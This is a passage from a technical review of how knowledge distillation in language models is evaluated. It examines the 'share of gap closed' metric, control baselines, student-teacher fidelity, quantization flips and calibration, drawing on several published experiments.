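| Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled student | Teacher's score | Gain | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
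| Llama 3 70B | 72.48 | 82.64 | 93.18 | 10.16 | 20.70 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.48 | 83.02 | 80.97 | 10.54 | 8.49 | 124% |

The two distilled students' scores differ by only five problems out of 1,319, but one closed half the gap to its teacher and the other closed more than the whole gap. Nearly all of the difference between these shares comes from the size of the gap. A weaker teacher narrows the gap, so the share closed can look better even if the student learns no more.

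A small gap also magnifies chance errors. If g is the share and the errors in the three scores are independent, its standard error is roughly

SE(g) = √( SE_student² + g² · SE_teacher² + (1 − g)² · SE_undistilled² ) / |teacher − undistilled student|

This gives a 95 percent margin of about 12 percentage points for the 70B teacher and about 40 for the 8B teacher.

When the gap is close to zero, the share can have the wrong sign. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, report scores for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student on MultiArith, 600 easy arithmetic problems. The student solved 581 problems before distillation and 583 after, and its 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 577. The formula therefore gives −50 percent, although the student improved. Papers that report a share should print the three scores next to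 it, and leave the share out if the gap is only a few points.

### Training the student without the teacher

Better formatting and practice can account for part of a distilled student's gain. To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers need a control, the same student trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps without the teacher's signal. The gain then splits into two parts:

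distilled − undistilled = (control − undistilled) + (distilled − control)

Only the last term measures what the teacher added.

In white-box distillation the control is easy to build, because researchers can train the student on the same text with or without the teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu trained their baseline on the same data in the same order, with the same random seed, and changed only the loss. In black-box distillation the teacher's text is the training data, so the control must use answers from another source. Those answers may be shorter, less accurate or formatted differently, and any of these differences could affect the score.

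Students in the control group can also have learned from another model. Ramesh and colleagues compared distilled students with control students fine-tuned on the same mathematics problems. ChatGPT had written the solution steps, so the control students were also learning from a stronger model. The comparison therefore measures what a Qwen or Llama teacher adds beyond training on ChatGPT's text.

On six mathematics tests, the smallest Qwen student, with 0.5 billion parameters, beat its control by an average of 10.4 points, and the 7-billion-parameter student beat its own by 0.2. These figures use the best distilled version of each student, chosen from nine versions of the small one and three of the large one. Having more versions to choose from favors the small student, though probably not by enough to explain a 10-point difference. On GSM8K, one distilled version of the 1.5-billion-parameter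 student scored 6.4 points below its control, and another scored 10.8 points above it.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how much the teacher's signal matters by adding random noise to the teacher's token scores. Moderate noise lowered the students' scores by a few points. With the strongest noise, the smallest student's mathematics average fell from 55.9 to 5.9 percent, below the 52.8 percent it reached with no Qwen teacher. Training on very noisy teacher scores harms the student, so it can't replace a control trained without a teacher.

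### Distillation against ordinary fine-tuning

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on up to 939,000 instructions with responses from the public Tulu 3 collection. The students were Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Their teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, was fine-tuned on the same examples. The distilled students learned from the teacher's probabilities, partly on text the students had generated.

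The table shows the distilled student's lead over the fine-tuned one in points, averaged over BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two instruction-following tests (IFEval and InFoBench).

| Training examples | 1B student | 3B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| 20,000 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 40,000 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 80,000 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 100,000 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
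| 150,000 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 200,000 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 500,000 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 939,000 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Distillation helped all three students when they had 40,000 examples or fewer. With more data it made little difference to the two larger students. The paper's text mentions gains of up to 5 points, but the largest average gain in its detailed results is 2.4.

Even the small gains may not all come from the teacher. Each distilled student started from the fine-tuned model and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data), so it had about twice as much training as that model. A fairer control would have continued ordinary fine-tuning for another two epochs. Extra passes probably matter most when there are few examples, which is also when distillation seemed to help.

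The average also hides opposite results on different tests. Distillation raised the IFEval score in 25 of the 27 comparisons but lowered the BBH score in 19. Researchers who tested only BBH, the only one of the usual six benchmarks used here, would have concluded that distillation mostly hurts. But some of the BBH scores are suspect. With 10,000 examples, the fine-tuned 3B student scored 0.35 percent and the distilled one scored 3.96 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the marking program probably couldn't read most of the answers.

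Liu and colleagues think distillation stops helping because a student with enough data has already learned most of what the teacher knows. This is hard to reconcile with their scores. With all the data, the 8B student averaged 51.6 percent after fine-tuning and 51.5 after distillation, both about 15 points below the teacher's 66.4.

The results support a narrower claim, that whatever made the teacher better on the tests was apparently hard to learn from its probabilities on the training text. The distillation loss was low from the start and didn't fall further, so the student's probabilities on that text already resembled the teacher's. The student's size wasn't the only obstacle, because a different teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, raised the student's average score by about 4 points with the same data.

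Distillation can help much more when training questions are scarce. Liu and colleagues also trained the students on about 1,100 ARC-Challenge questions. Distillation raised the 1B student from 26.7 to 38.1 percent and the 3B student from 64.3 to 68.7, but lowered the 8B student from 78.0 to 77.1, or about six questions on their test set. When the teacher wrote and answered another 100,000 questions in the style of the training set, the 1B student reached 70.3 percent. That gain includes the effect of much more practice on ARC-style questions, and the experiment did not include a student that got similar practice without the teacher.

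### Equal scores from different answers

Fidelity measures how often the student gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. Two models can have the same accuracy and low fidelity. Suppose both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with as little overlap as possible:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 40 | 30 |
| Teacher wrong | 30 | 0 |

If a teacher and student each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but never miss the same question, they agree on only 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about 9, and they would give the same wrong answer on only some of those 9. A perfect copy of the teacher would also score 70, but it would agree with the teacher on all 100.

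The possible difference between fidelity and accuracy depends on how often the teacher is wrong. On a question the teacher gets right, agreeing with the teacher and being right are the same thing, so

|fidelity − student's accuracy| ≤ 1 − teacher's accuracy

If a teacher scores 93 percent on ARC, a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher can differ by at most 7 points. In one experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the teacher scored 92.4 percent on ARC-Challenge. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's agreement with it from 50.9 to 54.4 percent, but the accuracy of that student's distilled versions was between 53.8 and 56.9 percent. The increase in agreement therefore adds little information beyond accuracy.

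The questions the teacher gets wrong are better evidence of what the student learned from it. If the distilled student chooses the teacher's wrong option much more often than the undistilled student does, it has learned something specific to that teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used a similar idea with image classifiers. It selected distilled students that were no more accurate than one trained without a teacher, and all four models scored between 69.2 and 70.1 percent. Images altered to fool the teacher fooled the distilled students more often than the undistilled one, which suggests they had picked up some of the teacher's weaknesses.

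A compressed model can score about the same as the original while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models, which store their parameters with fewer bits, with the originals on seven tests, including MMLU and ARC. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers were "flips", meaning they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

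The gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. This offsets the fact that a changed wrong answer must land on the one right option to count as a gain. When Llama-2-70B-Chat was quantized to four bits, 5 percent of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13 percent of its wrong ones. If it started with 60 right answers out of 100, it would lose 3 of those and change about 5 of the wrong ones, perhaps 2 of them to the right option. Accuracy would fall by one point, although five questions would be marked differently.

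On GSM8K, between 12 and 30 percent of marks flipped. Quantization may not have caused all of these flips, because Du and colleagues saw 19 of 100 GSM8K marks change for one model when they only switched between two 16-bit formats. A teacher's answers may differ when researchers rerun it on other hardware, so the agreement between its own runs is a sensible reference point for a student's fidelity.

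Flips matter if they reflect changes that a user would notice. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in MT-Bench, an open-ended conversation test that GPT-4 graded. They argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so researchers should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. The argument applies less directly to distillation. A company that replaces an expensive teacher with a cheap student may want identical behavior, but most developers would be glad if the student disagreed with its teacher's wrong answers.

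### Whether closer imitation makes a better student

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that students often remain surprisingly different from their teachers, even when the students are large enough to match them perfectly. A key reason is difficulty in optimization. The paper also reports that students that matched their teachers more closely didn't always do better on new data.

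Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation, in which the student has the same design as the teacher. On several datasets, higher agreement between student and teacher came with larger accuracy gains, although agreement never reached 100 percent.

Ramesh and colleagues found no such pattern in language models. The correlation between a student's gain and its agreement with the teacher was weak on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and negative on MultiArith (−0.63). They suggest that good students depart from their teachers' answers. There may be a simpler explanation, because the correlation combines students of different sizes. Small students gained the most from distillation, and large ones may have agreed with the teacher more often just because they were right more often. Together, these effects would produce a negative correlation even if imitation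 helped every student.

Their measure of reasoning fidelity has a different weakness. It uses BLEU, a machine translation metric, to count the phrases that the student's and teacher's solutions share. One student copied its teacher's steps but computed 28 × 4 as 56, so its answer was wrong, yet it received a high fidelity score. Another student reached the right answer by entirely different steps.

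Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, compared the next-token preferences of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student and its four-billion-parameter teacher. Before distillation, the two models preferred different tokens at 13.9 percent of positions in the student's mathematics solutions, which the researchers call forks. Distillation resolved 35.5 percent of these forks but created new disagreements equal to 12.9 percent of the original number, so the rate fell only to about 10.8 percent.

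Accuracy did not consistently rise as the student resolved more forks, and in some pairs of models it fell. Some students became less certain even of the tokens on which they and the teacher still agreed. The answers were sampled, so a less certain student was more likely to write a different token. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would have hidden some of this effect.

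The same paper shows that the teacher's choices could still greatly improve the student's accuracy. Without training the student, the researchers let it write solutions and replaced its token with the teacher's preferred one at about 90 percent of forks. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 74.5 percent, close to the teacher's 76.9. With about 25 replacements per solution, choosing the forks where the models disagreed most strongly gave 15 to 18 points more than choosing forks at random. An overall agreement rate counts every fork equally, so a student can improve it by learning to match the teacher at forks that have little effect on accuracy.

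### Students that beat their teachers

The three-billion-parameter student that scored 83.02 percent on GSM8K beat its 8B teacher's 80.97 percent by 27 problems. This lead is smaller than the unpaired 95 percent margin of 2.9 points, so the choice of questions could explain it. The student also beat the teacher on a 15 percent sample of MMLU-Pro, by 40.02 to 39.88 percent, a lead of two or three questions.

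Task training is another likely cause. The student was trained on GSM8K's training problems and most of the remaining MMLU-Pro questions, while the teacher was used without further training. The student's 2-point lead became a 4-point deficit on GSM-Plus's altered problems, which differ from those it was trained on. The teacher scored 68.19 percent there and the student 64.24.

The prompt may also have suited the student better. The student had trained on solutions in one fixed layout, and the teacher might have done better with a prompt chosen for it. A good way to test both explanations is to give the teacher the same training as the student. Ramesh and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their teachers on the task, and no student then averaged higher than its teacher in mathematics or common sense. One 3B student nearly matched its 7B teacher in mathematics, averaging 76.9 percent against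 77.8, and the two were one problem apart on GSM8K.

A student can still genuinely surpass its teacher, and the method in Zhang and colleagues' experiment offers a plausible way. The teacher answered each training question many times, and the researchers treated an answer as correct only if at least 70 percent of the low-temperature attempts agreed on it. Such a majority answer is usually more reliable than a single greedy one. The student first imitated the solutions that reached the majority answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the student's own solutions, using a reward model trained to distinguish good solutions from bad. Imitating the teacher's answers without filtering gave 79.75 percent, slightly below the teacher, and imitating only the filtered answers gave 79.91. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the further rise to 83.02.

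Lu and Liu found a clearer case in models they trained from scratch. Their teacher had the same size and training budget as the student and differed only in its random seed. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On 11 collections of text unlike the training data, the teacher averaged 15.6 and the undistilled student 15.7. Distillation lowered the student's perplexity by an average of 3.5 percent, enough to put it ahead of the teacher. The share of the gap closed would be several hundred percent, which again shows that this measure means little when the gap is tiny. Lu and Liu picked the best of six settings for each type of test, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

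### Abilities the six benchmarks leave out

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that these student models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks with few examples in the training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its factual accuracy. Students have improved a lot since then, but a multiple-choice test still doesn't measure how often a model invents facts when it writes freely.

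The six accuracy scores also don't measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives its answers 70 percent probability. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 80 million tokens of educational web text and measured several abilities without examples in the prompt. They measured calibration error and perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

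| Measure | Undistilled student | Distilled student | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 19.4 | 20.5 | 28.9 | 12% |
| Average accuracy on five tests | 61.9 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 21% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 30.5 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 46% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 64% |

The same student closed between 12 and 64 percent of the gap, depending on the measure. It did best at predicting text, the task most like its training. The main results don't include a student trained on the same text without the teacher, so some of the gain may have come from the text rather than the teacher.

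One method can also be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. Tavor and colleagues' own method, which trains only on the 20 percent of positions where the student is least certain, raised accuracy slightly further, to 64.8 percent. But its calibration error was 27.6, slightly higher than with ordinary distillation.

Safety is harder to judge from these sources. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that a student can keep its teacher's accuracy and still become less truthful or worse at ethical judgments, partly because the training text rarely covers such cases. They adjusted distilled GPT-2 students with pairs of good and bad answers. Scores improved by 5 to 9 percent on ethics and 2 to 5 percent on truthfulness, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6 percent, so these behaviors can change with little change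 in a standard measure of ability. But the students had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores come from comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't show what a modern student would write in response to a dangerous request.

Some benchmark gains carry over to other tests. The 3B student that fell behind its teacher on GSM-Plus, a set of altered problems it hadn't trained on, still improved there from 45.5 to 64.2 percent and closed 83 percent of the gap. Memorized answers can't explain a gain that large, though practice with the same style of problem may explain part of it.

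Tavor and colleagues also distilled their student using only GSM8K's training problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 68.2 to 71.6 percent, and its average over all five tests rose from 61.9 to 64.5. If the five tests count equally, the other four, which cover science, common sense and word prediction, improved by an average of about 2.4 points. This matched the result of distilling on general web text.

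Lu and Liu, whose experiments have the stronger control, also found that distillation helped more on unfamiliar text. When the teacher was the same size as the student but had been trained on six times as much text, the student's perplexity improved by 3.3 percent on text like the training data and by 7.6 percent on the 11 other collections.
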